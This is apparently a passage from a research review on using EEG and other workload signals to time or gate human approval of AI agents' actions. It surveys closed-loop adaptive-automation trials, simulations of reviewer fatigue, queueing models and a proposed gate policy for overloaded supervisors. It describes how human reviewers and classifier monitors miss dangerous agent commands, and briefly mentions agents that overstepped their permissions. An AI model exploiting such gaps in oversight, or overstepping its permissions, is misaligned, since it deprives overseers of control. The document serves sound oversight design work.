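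*Cognitive state monitoring and the design of adaptive instruction in digital environments* argues for training a decoder on one task and testing it on another, and discusses how differences in perception and movement can distort workload measurements. Yuan and colleagues cite an encouraging experiment in which a decoder trained on a memory test reached 76% accuracy on pilots in a flight simulator. Their summary does not give the number of workload levels, so it is hard to tell how far above chance this was.

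Reading an agent's plan, code or log, like flying, requires a person to hold information in mind, compare it with a goal and notice when something is wrong. If frontal theta reflects that shared effort, part of a decoder trained on flying might still work. But the approval task has no joystick, involves much more reading and can switch from a line of code to a payment within seconds. It may also use different parts of the brain. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites brain-imaging research in which understanding code mainly involved the left side of the brain, while writing it involved both.

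In their own experiment, the researchers studied 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark. Each student spent 20 minutes on a Java programming task with ChatGPT and 20 minutes on another without it. The researchers measured EEG, eye movements and blinks in all the students, and heart activity and skin conductance in the 34 from Italy. They also collected workload ratings and scored the finished code for correctness.

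The ratio of theta to alpha was lower when students used ChatGPT, which Burelli and colleagues interpret as reduced mental engagement. The difference appeared only in the first task. Being in the second task lowered the ratio almost as much as using ChatGPT did. AI use and task order together accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratio, while stable differences between students accounted for roughly another 22%. If a gate had applied one threshold to all of these students, its decisions would have depended far more on which student was working than on whether that student was using ChatGPT.

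The meaning of a signal such as blinking can change with the work. In the middle of the task, students who blinked more were less likely to produce good code with ChatGPT but more likely to do so without it. A decoder that had learned the relationship from work without ChatGPT would have misjudged the students using it. The researchers ran many such comparisons, so this reversal needs to be replicated, but it is a reason not to assume that a signal keeps its meaning when people start working with AI.

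The experiment did not train a workload decoder or measure pupil size. The students wrote code with help rather than supervising an agent, so the results do not show whether they would have stopped a dangerous action. A lower theta-to-alpha ratio might mean that ChatGPT left them with more capacity to check, or that they were checking less.

A search in December 2026 found no workload decoder validated on decisions to approve or reject an AI agent's actions. A validation test would have to use people, days and requests that were not in the decoder's training data. It would also need easy and hard requests that took similar amounts of reading, because otherwise the decoder might only detect that someone was reading for longer.

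### The price of calibration

Calibration time ranges from minutes to hours. Aricò and colleagues used six minutes of simulated air traffic for each student controller. Feltman and colleagues needed a separate visit to find each pilot's limits, and the US Army's individual models used at least 6.8 hours of data per person. The four flight segments in the Cessna experiment totaled about six and a half minutes, which was not enough to predict a new segment for the same pilot.

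Data from other people might shorten the process. In the experiment on blood-oxygen signals, adding a group model to a model based on two of the person's own runs raised the score from 0.319 to 0.378 in the same laboratory. It did not improve the score in the other laboratory. A company might get a similar benefit if all its supervisors used the same equipment for the same work.

Nobody has established how long a calibration lasts for a supervisor of AI agents. The competition shows that a week can be too long, even for a decoder trained on two earlier sessions, so the cautious choice is to recalibrate every time the person puts on the headset. At six minutes a day for 220 working days, this would take 22 hours a year per supervisor, not counting the time to fit the electrodes. The company would also keep needing new approval requests of known difficulty, since supervisors would soon learn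 the old ones.

There is no reliable figure for how many people a decoder does not work for. In the light-aircraft experiment, Haseeb and colleagues could not use the recordings of 5 of the 22 pilots, mostly because the data were not synchronised correctly. Accuracy for the other 17 ranged from 60% to 98%, and four were below 75%. The test was lenient, so more pilots might fall below 75% on another day. In the flight-simulator experiment by Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues, theta fell instead of rising at the hardest level in a quarter of the participants.

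A company could look for such people by recording a second easy run and a second hard run after each calibration and checking whether the decoder can tell the two apart. This would raise the recording time from six minutes to twelve, and anyone who failed the check would need a gate that doesn't use the sensor.

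## What happened when a workload signal controlled the automation?

Experiments have used EEG to control automation since the 1990s, and in several of them people did slightly better with this control than without it. It is less clear that the brain signal was the reason, because most recent trials compared people who could receive help with people who could not. The help might have worked just as well if it had come at other times.

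### The first closed loops

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes a loop built at NASA to check whether automated flight decks suited human abilities. A computer calculated an engagement index from the operator's EEG and used it to switch a task between manual and automatic control.

The loop could use negative or positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the task became automatic when engagement rose and returned to the person when it fell, to keep engagement steady. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so a person whose attention was drifting had even less to attend to. If an index tracks engagement, negative feedback should produce frequent switches between modes, while positive feedback should produce long spells in one mode. Of the four indices that Pope and colleagues tried, beta divided by the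 sum of alpha and theta showed this contrast best.

The study tested the index, not whether the loop helped anyone. It involved only six people and reported only the pattern of switching, as Freeman (1995) points out in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*. Freeman repeated it with 36 students and also measured their performance on the MATB's joystick-tracking task. The computer updated the index every two seconds and switched the task according to whether the index was rising or falling. Four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback alternated.

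Students tracked the target better under negative feedback than under positive feedback, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03, a reduction of 8%. Because of technical problems, this result covers only the last 18 students. Positive feedback reversed the intended control rule, so the gap could mean that negative feedback helped or that positive feedback did harm. The gap did not differ significantly between the three indices, although only one of them produced the expected switching. If the brain signal caused the improvement, that index should have produced a larger one, but six students per index were too few to show this.

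Later experiments were also encouraging. *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* reports that such a loop could moderate people's engagement while they did one or several MATB tasks. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, cites experiments by Freeman's group (1999, 2000) and by Prinzel and colleagues (2000) that found better tracking.

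### Separating the aid from its timing

Suppose a simpler display makes a controller respond 10% faster whenever it is on, and it is on half the time. Responses will be about 5% faster on average whether an EEG decoder or a coin toss switches it on. The decoder improves on the coin toss only if the display helps more at the times the decoder switches it on. To test this, researchers need a comparison group whose members get the same amount of aid at times unrelated to their own brain activity.

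Experimenters can yoke participants by pairing each person whose workload signal controls the automation with a partner who receives a replay of the same switches between modes. Both people get the same number of switches and the same time in each mode, but only the first person's signal causes the switches.

Bailey and colleagues did this with 40 students and analyzed data from 36. Half worked in a live loop that switched the tracking task when their engagement index moved away from a baseline measured during practice. The other half were their yoked partners. Everyone also balanced fuel between tanks and watched four gauges that an automated system was supposed to correct. A red light normally showed that the system had detected a fault. When the system missed one, the light stayed off and the student had ten seconds to press a key. Detecting these missed faults is the measure in these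 experiments that comes closest to catching an AI agent's mistake.

| Measure | Own EEG switched the task | Partner's EEG switched the task |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 |
| Fuel-balancing error | 159.8 | 146.3 |
| Automation failures caught | 87% | 77% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The ten-point gap in failures caught would matter a great deal if real, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spread gives a range from 8 points worse to 27 points better with the person's own EEG. The only significant benefit was among students who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. They recalled fewer readings than other students when a partner's EEG controlled the switching, but about as many when their own did. This was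 one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

Two other experiments that controlled for timing did favour the physiological signal. In 2003, Prinzel and colleagues compared people whose own EEG switched the tracking task with yoked partners and a third group on a random schedule. The first group tracked better and reported lower workload. In 2007, Wilson and Russell used physiological signals to trigger aid for people operating simulated uncrewed aircraft. Performance improved more with this aid than with randomly timed aid. It also improved more when the researchers set the difficulty level for triggering aid for each operator instead of using a group average.

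Russell's earlier thesis, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, reported that aiding the operator through a similar loop raised mission effectiveness by 67%. That figure alone does not show how much of the gain came from the aid itself and how much from its timing, so the later comparison with random aid is more informative.

Timing automation by a person's own signals can probably help, at least on a simulated task with a decoder fitted to that person. Bailey and colleagues found no clear benefit, but their groups were small, so their result does not contradict this. It does suggest that the effect is not large or reliable enough to take for granted.

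Their second experiment let students ask for help themselves instead, by pressing a key that automated the tracking task for ten seconds. These students rated their workload at 73.5, compared with 60.5 for yoked partners who got the same help without asking, and they balanced the fuel less accurately. Deciding when to ask apparently added to their workload. A supervisor with eleven requests waiting might have the same trouble with a button marked "I'm overloaded". This supports using some kind of automatic trigger, but not necessarily EEG, since the yoked students in both experiments reported workload close to that of the students in the EEG loop.

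### Helping controllers in heavy traffic

The later trials used more realistic work but no longer controlled for timing. In the best documented trial, by Aricò and colleagues, a nine-electrode decoder ran live while 12 student air traffic controllers handled simulated traffic. In calibration, the decoder distinguished easy traffic from hard with 75% accuracy. When its 30-second average passed a student's threshold, the radar screen changed, but the student still made every decision. The screen hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio, and marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of a blinking label.

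Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aid available and one without, in random order. For each comparison, the table gives the *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05.

| Comparison | *p* |
|---|---|
| Aid came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic | .04 |
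| Responses were faster with aid available | .045 |
| Self-rated workload was lower with aid available | .068 |
| EEG workload in hard traffic was lower with aid available | .04 |
| EEG workload was higher in hard traffic than in easy traffic, without aid | .03 |
| EEG workload in hard and easy traffic, with aid available | .65 |
| EEG workload in easy traffic, with and without aid available | .95 |

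The aid came on mostly when traffic was heavy, EEG workload then fell, and easy traffic was unaffected, as would be expected if the system worked. But all the significant results are close to the significance threshold. With seven comparisons, a standard correction for multiple testing would require a *p*-value below about .007, and none comes near it. The discussion section also cites the workload ratings as confirmation, although the difference in ratings was not significant.

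The improvement in response times is the most useful result because it does not depend on EEG or on the students' opinions. Aricò and colleagues averaged seven interaction times, such as how long a student took to choose a new heading from a menu, and adjusted them for the number of aircraft handled. The measure does not include wrong instructions or aircraft that came too close together. Handling menus quickly is a reasonable goal in air traffic control, but faster responses could be a bad sign in an approval gate, because a supervisor can speed up by reading less.

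The drop in EEG workload is harder to interpret because the same signal both triggered the aid and measured its success. Removing aircraft from a screen changes what the person sees and where they look. That could alter the EEG even if the work took as much effort as before.

The main limitation is still that the trial compared students with aid only to students without it. The aided students did better, but that could simply mean that a less cluttered radar screen is easier to use. The trial had no group with randomly timed aid, no yoked partners, and no scenario in which the improved screen stayed on throughout. The hard traffic also always came last, so a decoder whose output drifted upwards over 15 minutes would have switched the aid on more often in the hard part without detecting workload at all.

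A yoked control would have replayed one student's switches to another. Because every student met heavy traffic at about the same point, those switches would still have come mostly in heavy traffic. This would have tested whether following each student's own brain activity helped more than following the traffic. A random schedule would have tested whether the timing of the switches mattered at all.

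Aricò and colleagues cite one earlier trial in a realistic setting, in which four controllers worked with a system that used both EEG and traffic measures. The controllers felt they performed better when the adaptation was on, but that difference was not significant either.

### A decoder trained on other pilots

A company would like to buy a decoder that works without calibration. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) tested such a decoder live with 15 pilots from the Royal Netherlands Air Force. They had trained it on data from six other pilots, who changed speed in a simulated aircraft with and without a memory task played through headphones. It had told these two conditions apart with 78% accuracy, but that figure came from random splits of the six pilots' data, so it does not show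 how well the decoder would work for a new pilot.

In the trial, each pilot flew a simple manoeuvre for 120 seconds. The decoder then labelled the whole flight as high or low workload, and the next flight was one level easier or harder accordingly. The five levels ranged from clear weather to fog with a sloping bank of cloud that looked like the horizon. Each pilot flew five flights adjusted this way, starting at level 3, and another five in a fixed order from level 1 to level 5.

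The adaptive and fixed sequences did not differ significantly in self-rated workload, engagement, simulator sickness or flying accuracy. After the researchers explained the difference, ten of the 15 pilots said they preferred the adaptive version. But none had noticed that it was responding to their workload, so they may have preferred the idea of it, or the less predictable order.

For five of the pilots, the decoder assigned the same workload label after every flight, whatever the difficulty. Under the rules of the loop, a pilot always labelled "low" would fly levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and one always labelled "high" would fly levels 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. In both cases, the sequence was as fixed as the one it was supposed to improve on, and it moved the pilot to the hardest or easiest level.

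van Weelden and colleagues think the decoder faced two problems at once, new people and a new task. It had learned to recognise a second task that pilots listened to, but in the trial the difficulty came from poor visibility. It may therefore have been detecting listening, or the effort of doing two things at once. They recommend a short calibration for each pilot and training data from the task on which the decoder will be used.

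Workload-driven training may still be useful despite this result. With 15 pilots, the data are compatible with the type of sequence explaining anywhere from none to 29% of the relevant variation in flying accuracy. Comparing averages may also have missed a benefit. The fixed sequence ran from very easy to very hard, so its average level was 3. A good adaptive system might keep a pilot near level 3 throughout, with the same average workload but fewer extremes. Comparing one workload rating per sequence would not detect that improvement.

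The delay is a more basic problem for an approval gate. The loop collected two minutes of EEG before each decision, which affected only the next flight. A supervisor could approve several requests before such a gate reacted to the first.

The trial compared adaptation with a sequence that also changed in difficulty, which is fairer than comparing aid with no aid. It still could not isolate the effect of timing, because the two sequences differed in starting level and order. van Weelden and colleagues suggest that future trials add a sham sequence that looks adaptive but is fixed or random.

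### Giving tasks back to people who have drifted

A system can also use a workload signal to give more to do to a person who has lost track of what reliable automation is doing, a state researchers call being out of the loop. A supervisor who has watched five agents work for an hour without incident is at risk of this.

In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested a live system that returned tasks to air traffic controllers when their attention fell. Fourteen professional Italian controllers watched simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. At the high level of automation, software guided the traffic and resolved most problems, and the controllers were told to step in only if aircraft might get too close to each other. At the low level, they accepted each aircraft by hand, resolved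 conflicts themselves and answered questions about the traffic on the screen. The screen also highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for some time.

Every five minutes, the system chose between the two automation levels using an EEG estimate of vigilance, or sustained attention. Each controller also worked through a scenario where the automation stayed at the high level.

| Measure | Automation always high | EEG chose the level |
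|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score (calibrated from 0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time that the EEG system classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 |

The first two differences were significant. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not test the third, and the difference in workload ratings was not significant. Eye tracking gave some independent support, because controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive scenario (*p* = .045). This does not necessarily mean that they were more alert, because at the low level they had to accept new aircraft by hand, which gave them a reason to look.

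The vigilance score may also reflect things other than vigilance. To calibrate it, Di Flumeri and colleagues recorded each controller for 15 minutes, asking two questions early on to keep the controller alert, and labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. The decoder could have learned to detect slow drift in the signal instead of vigilance. Drift alone cannot explain the difference between the two scenarios, since both lasted 45 minutes and their order was random. But clicking and making decisions could change the EEG directly, so the score may partly show that the controllers were busier.

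Di Flumeri and colleagues say in the abstract that performance measures supported the result, but in the article they report no measure of how well the controllers did their job. They explain that the automation left too few manual actions to assess. The same difficulty would arise when people supervise AI agents, because a person may approve correct requests for hours without revealing whether they would notice a wrong one.

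Di Flumeri and colleagues did not test whether returning tasks to the controller at random times would also slow the decline in vigilance. They would expect it to, but less effectively because the returns would not match the controller's needs. Four of them worked for BrainSigns, a company that develops this kind of EEG technology, which is another reason to test this control condition.

If returning work to people is what helps, an office might not need a sensor. It could have a supervisor do part of the agents' work at regular intervals, such as reconciling a batch of invoices by hand. More approval prompts would probably be a poor substitute, because the controllers got real decisions to make, and repeated prompts are a likely cause of inattention.

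In *Keeping pilots in the loop*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues designed a system for cruising flight that could both take tasks from the pilot and return them. They developed and tested it on recordings, and it never controlled an aircraft or a simulator. Twenty-four cadet pilots each flew three simulated cruises of about an hour, one with full automation, one with the automatic thrust control off, and one with the autopilot off as well.

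From time to time a tablet turned red and made a sound, and the pilot had to touch it. Pilots took about 1.01 seconds to react under full automation, 0.86 under partial automation and 0.99 in manual flight. (These times are converted from the article's figures, which are labelled as seconds but must be milliseconds.) Self-rated workload was 24, 30 and 59, in the same order. Yiu and colleagues treated partial automation as the best state because pilots reacted fastest and workload was still low.

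The design has two stages. The first classifies a pilot's EEG by which of the three flights it most resembles. The system should add automation if the EEG resembles manual flight and change nothing if it resembles partial automation. If it resembles full automation, a second stage classifies whether the pilot is out of the loop, using slow reactions as the label. If so, the system should return some control to the pilot.

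The best model scored 99.2% in the first stage and 99.1% in the second. Yiu and colleagues tested it on a random tenth of the windows from the same flights as its training data, so leakage may have inflated both figures.

Even if the 99% accuracy were valid, the first stage would have a problem, because its labels are the automation settings, which are already available from the aircraft. A perfect classifier would output "manual" whenever a pilot flew by hand, and the system would respond by adding automation, whether or not the pilot was struggling. The second stage is more promising because its labels come from how fast people reacted. It still needs a test on new flights, and then one in which its output changes the automation.

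### How a trial for approval gates would differ

| Trial | People | Did the signal control anything live? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | 6 | Yes | Reversed feedback | One index gave the expected switching |
| Freeman | 36 | Yes | Reversed feedback | Tracking error 8% lower, in 18 people |
| Bailey and colleagues | 36 | Yes | Yoked partners | No significant overall difference |
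| Aricò and colleagues | 12 | Yes | No aid | Faster responses, ratings not significantly lower |
| van Weelden and colleagues | 15 | Yes, between flights | Fixed sequence | No significant difference |
| Di Flumeri and colleagues | 14 | Yes, every five minutes | Constant high automation | Higher EEG vigilance, no measure of job performance |
| Yiu and colleagues | 24 | No | None | High accuracy on recordings only |

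In a trial of a workload-triggered gate, requests to people in one group would be held when their own signals showed high workload. Each person would have a yoked partner in a second group, who would get the same holds at the same times whatever their own signals showed. The researchers would plant dangerous requests and count how many each group rejected. They would need far more people than any of these experiments had. In Anthropic's test, people rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from that rate to 20%, a trial would need about 530 people per group if each person saw one planted request. Planting several per person would reduce the number of people needed, but those who spotted one might start looking for the others.

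## What should happen when the supervisor is overloaded?

When workload was high, the system in most of the closed-loop trials made the person's job easier, usually by automating part of it. That rule wouldn't work unchanged for approvals, because agents would face the fewest checks when the supervisor was least likely to notice a mistake. Requiring more approvals during overload would be no better, because it would lengthen a queue that the supervisor already can't clear.

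Most agents can stop between steps and wait for the supervisor to catch up, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying while its pilot does. An approval gate can therefore delay an action, send it to someone else, or forbid it for the time being.

### Letting an AI system decide

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) turns the aviation rule into an algorithm for classifying images. A learned policy assigns each image to a human expert or an AI classifier, taking into account how many images the expert has already handled. Early in a session it sends hard images to the expert, but later it sends even those to the classifier. The experts are simulated. One starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100%, then declines towards 70%. If the classifier gets 80% of hard images right, it makes sense to switch once the expert's accuracy falls below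 that.

This works because the expert and the classifier are independent and do the same job. An agent that approved its own request would add no second opinion.

When the supervisor is overloaded, a separate classifier could check the agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, so an overloaded person may well be the weaker check on many actions. This is a reason to run a classifier all the time, regardless of the supervisor's measured workload. It is a weaker reason to let the classifier replace the person in approving an irreversible deletion, because the classifier also missed some real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

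### Why more sign-offs can let more danger through

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan adapts the idea of a tiring expert to approval gates. The simulated reviewer becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. If ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The probability then falls to 80% at the 35th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

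Turan tested this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately emphasizing hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. A guard program scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, let those below a threshold run without review, and sent the rest to the reviewer. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer tires sooner and misses more.

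| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything let through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 when the guard escalated 64%.

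This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to real reviewers. A reviewer who starts out perfect and drops to 20% can save a lot of attention by skipping routine requests. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, so showing them fewer requests would have saved much less. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no better at refusing unwanted actions.

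The best rate in real systems would probably be much lower than 64%, because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, whereas most real requests are harmless. It would also depend on who decides what counts as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in different roles, it labelled 45 of them safe as a "cautious" reviewer and 87 as a "pragmatic" one.

The simulation also models fatigue more than overload. The reviewer's reliability depends on the total number of requests, not on how quickly they arrive, and it never recovers, so holding requests would not help this reviewer. The simulation therefore supports sending people fewer requests or changing the reviewer, but it can't show whether holding requests would help in practice.

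### Holding and queueing

Holding an action is the simplest response to overload. For example, the database agent's supervisor loses almost nothing if the old customer records stay in place for another half hour. When several requests are on hold, the gate also has to schedule the release of each one.

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, worked out the best timing for a person whose speed depends on how busy they have been. They describe recent busyness by a number *x* between 0 and 1, which changes according to

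d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*) / τ,

where *b* is 1 while the person is working and 0 while they are idle, and τ controls how long past work continues to matter. The time needed for a task can be U-shaped, so that people are slow when they have had little to do, faster at medium levels and slow again when overworked. Savla and Frazzoli proved that a simple rule is the best possible one for keeping up with incoming tasks: release the next task only when *x* is below a fixed threshold. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a related model in which the person's speed also changes during a task, and a threshold rule is still the best.

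Short pauses can make a queue move faster. As an invented example, suppose that τ is five minutes, and that a supervisor who works without a break needs 60 seconds per request but only 30 seconds when *x* is 0.7. The gate releases a request when *x* falls to 0.7. The supervisor spends 30 seconds on it, which raises *x* to about 0.73, and then waits 12 seconds while *x* falls back to 0.7. Each request takes 42 seconds, so the supervisor handles about 86 an hour instead of 60.

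The model covers only how fast the supervisor works, and a fast supervisor may be careless. It also doesn't require brain signals, because *x* can come from a log of when the person was working.

At least one study has tested a sensor in this role. *A Real-Time Interruption Management System Based on Eye-Tracking Data* describes a classifier that used pupil data to postpone interruptions in an air traffic control simulator until the next period of low workload. The classifier distinguished high from low workload with 76% accuracy. That figure measures how well the system timed interruptions, not whether people then handled them better.

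A gate that holds approval requests until the supervisor's measured workload falls needs a safeguard, because workload can also fall when the supervisor has given up on the queue. The gate might require a short break before it releases any requests. It should then release them one at a time, since releasing them all together would overload the supervisor again.

Held requests need a time limit too. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes "bounded deferral", in which software holds an interruption while the user is busy, up to a time limit. Researchers found that medium-urgency emails could wait three minutes and low-urgency ones four. When the limit expires, an email can appear on the screen, but an approval request should go to another reviewer or expire without granting permission, because letting the action go ahead automatically would treat the supervisor's overload as approval.

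Letting some requests expire may be better than answering them all. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) models an operator who is more likely to decide correctly with more time, while the waiting tasks steadily lose value. The best policy in this model is to drop some tasks. An approval gate would do this by refusing a request and letting the agent ask again later.

An approval can also become outdated during a hold. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, especially after a delay. Suppose the supervisor confirmed at noon that the new database was complete, and the gate then held the deletion of the old one for an hour. If customers placed orders in the old database during that hour, deleting it would destroy those orders,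 so somebody has to check again that the new database is complete.

### Slowing the agents, changing the reviewer, or narrowing permissions

Queueing can't help for long if requests keep arriving faster than the supervisor can answer them. If five agents each make 20 requests an hour, a supervisor who can handle 86 an hour falls behind by 14 every hour. Slowing each agent to 17 requests an hour would solve this, but the work would take longer.

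Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents, or add reviewers. Pausing the low-priority agents seems better than slowing all five equally, because the three agents fixing software faults could stop for an hour while the agent paying invoices carried on and met its deadlines.

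Bringing in another reviewer avoids most of the delay. Turan's formula gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through a list of 125 requests, a single reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees every request misses about 52% of the dangerous ones. Two such reviewers who share the list miss about 23%, and five miss none because each sees only 25 requests. Real reviewers would do worse, because they make mistakes even when fresh.

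A new reviewer also lacks context, so they need the original instruction, a record of what the agent has done, and time to read both. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should have the right expertise and should not benefit from the approval. All these conditions may be hard to meet in an office with two supervisors. If both are overloaded at once, their gates could keep passing the same request back and forth unless the system limits transfers.

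Narrowing what the agent may do helps an overloaded supervisor only if it reduces the number of requests. The gate should therefore forbid some actions temporarily and let the agent continue with safer ones, because requiring approval for more types of action would lengthen the queue. The database agent could keep copying and comparing records but not delete any, and the payment agent could prepare transfers without sending them. Mitchell and colleagues call such limits "bounded autonomy specifications".

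They also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all the changes together. The supervisor could then review twenty prepared payments together after the busy period. This may help the supervisor notice that two payments are for the same invoice, but only if they look at all twenty.

### Combining workload with risk

The Communications Scheduler, an early system which Honeywell built for soldiers on foot, handled each incoming message according to the soldier's workload and the message's priority. *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) describes the system, which estimated each soldier's capacity to take in information. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) reports an outdoor test of it with wearable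 brain and heart sensors.

An approval gate could use a similar scheme, based on the action's risk instead of the message's priority. It also has to account for whether waiting would cause harm.

| Supervisor's state | Low risk, easy to undo | High risk, can wait | High risk, **waiting also does harm** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate workload | Proceeds under standing rules | Supervisor reviews it | Supervisor reviews it first |
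| Overload | Proceeds under the same rules, and low-priority agents pause | Gate holds it, then sends it to a fresh reviewer if the hold reaches its limit | Goes to a fresh reviewer at once, with a fallback prepared in advance |
| Underload or loss of attention | Proceeds under the same rules | Supervisor must examine the evidence and give a reason | Gate alerts the supervisor and a second reviewer together |

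In this scheme, an overload reading never gives an agent more freedom. Low-risk actions proceed because their risk is low, and they would proceed even without a sensor.

The difficult cases are in the right-hand column. Suppose an agent detects an intruder in the company's network and asks to disconnect the main customer server. Disconnecting it by mistake would stop the business, but waiting ten minutes could let the intruder copy the records. An agent halfway through moving a database may have locked the old version before the new one works, so customers can't place orders until the move finishes. Pausing is not a safe default in either case.

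The company has to prepare for such cases before anyone is overloaded. It could authorise a limited, easily reversed action, such as blocking the intruder's account but leaving the server running. It could also require the database agent to ask for approval before it locks anything, so that any hold happens while both versions are usable. Reid and colleagues recommend letting reviewers roll back an agent's actions as well as stop the agent, which would make some of these decisions less risky.

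An underloaded supervisor needs different treatment, because they have spare capacity and may not be using it. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue for deliberately adding friction to AI systems, for example by showing people conflicting arguments from several agents and asking them to justify their choice. They have not tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that friction could produce confusion instead of careful thought. It might help a supervisor who has been clicking "yes" for an hour to pay attention again, but it would probably make things worse for one with eleven requests waiting. The gate would therefore need to distinguish inattention from overload before adding friction.

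### Forced and voluntary handover

A system can reassign tasks itself, or suggest a change and let the person decide. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours each. They did four MATB tasks at once, including balancing fuel and responding to warning lights.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks in varying order. In two, the system automated tasks or gave them back to the aviator without asking. In the other two, it suggested each change by turning a switch red or green, and the aviator decided. The researchers also varied the display. The detailed version showed the current workload estimate and the automation thresholds, and let aviators adjust some settings, while the sparse version showed only the switches.

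The automation was controlled by a task model rather than a sensor, because the researchers thought it was not yet technically feasible to turn noisy physiological signals into usable commands. The model contained a workload score for each of the 192 possible combinations of tasks, and the system looked up the score for the combination currently on the screen. The experiment therefore tested what should happen after a trigger fires, not whether EEG or pupil size could provide the trigger.

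From time to time, the simulation froze and the aviators answered questions about the current state of the tasks (perception), the broader situation (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection).

| Average result | Sparse display, forced | Sparse display, voluntary | Detailed display, forced | Detailed display, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
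| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (0–100) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |

Voluntary handover clearly preserved comprehension. This may be partly because one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had flipped the switches themselves would remember that more easily. They did slightly worse on perception, perhaps because they had to attend to the suggestions.

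Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handover preserved trust, mainly because the aviators spent less time watching the fuel task when they had chosen to automate it. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Less watching is not obviously an improvement for an approval gate. The researchers had set the automation to perform the fuel task at only about 80%, and a supervisor who trusts an agent that unreliable might still do well to monitor it.

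The conclusion about displays is harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues report that the detailed display significantly raised workload, based on a statistical combination of ten measures. But the aviators' own ratings were almost the same with both displays. Only two individual measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly, and the published averages for both are better with the detailed display. The averages for projection are also better with it, although Vogl and colleagues state the opposite in the text. The direction of the combined scores is arbitrary, which might explain the contradiction.

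In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller information came with higher workload, but people also approved fewer unsafe requests. The higher workload is therefore weak evidence for hiding information from a supervisor. If an overloaded supervisor can't take in the full record, holding the request until they can seems safer than showing them only part of the record.

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handover as the default. They would reserve forced handover for emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear explanation and a quick way for the pilot to take back control. But students in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues reported higher workload when they had to decide for themselves when to ask for help. The Army system suggested when to hand over, which may be why voluntary handover did not significantly raise workload there.

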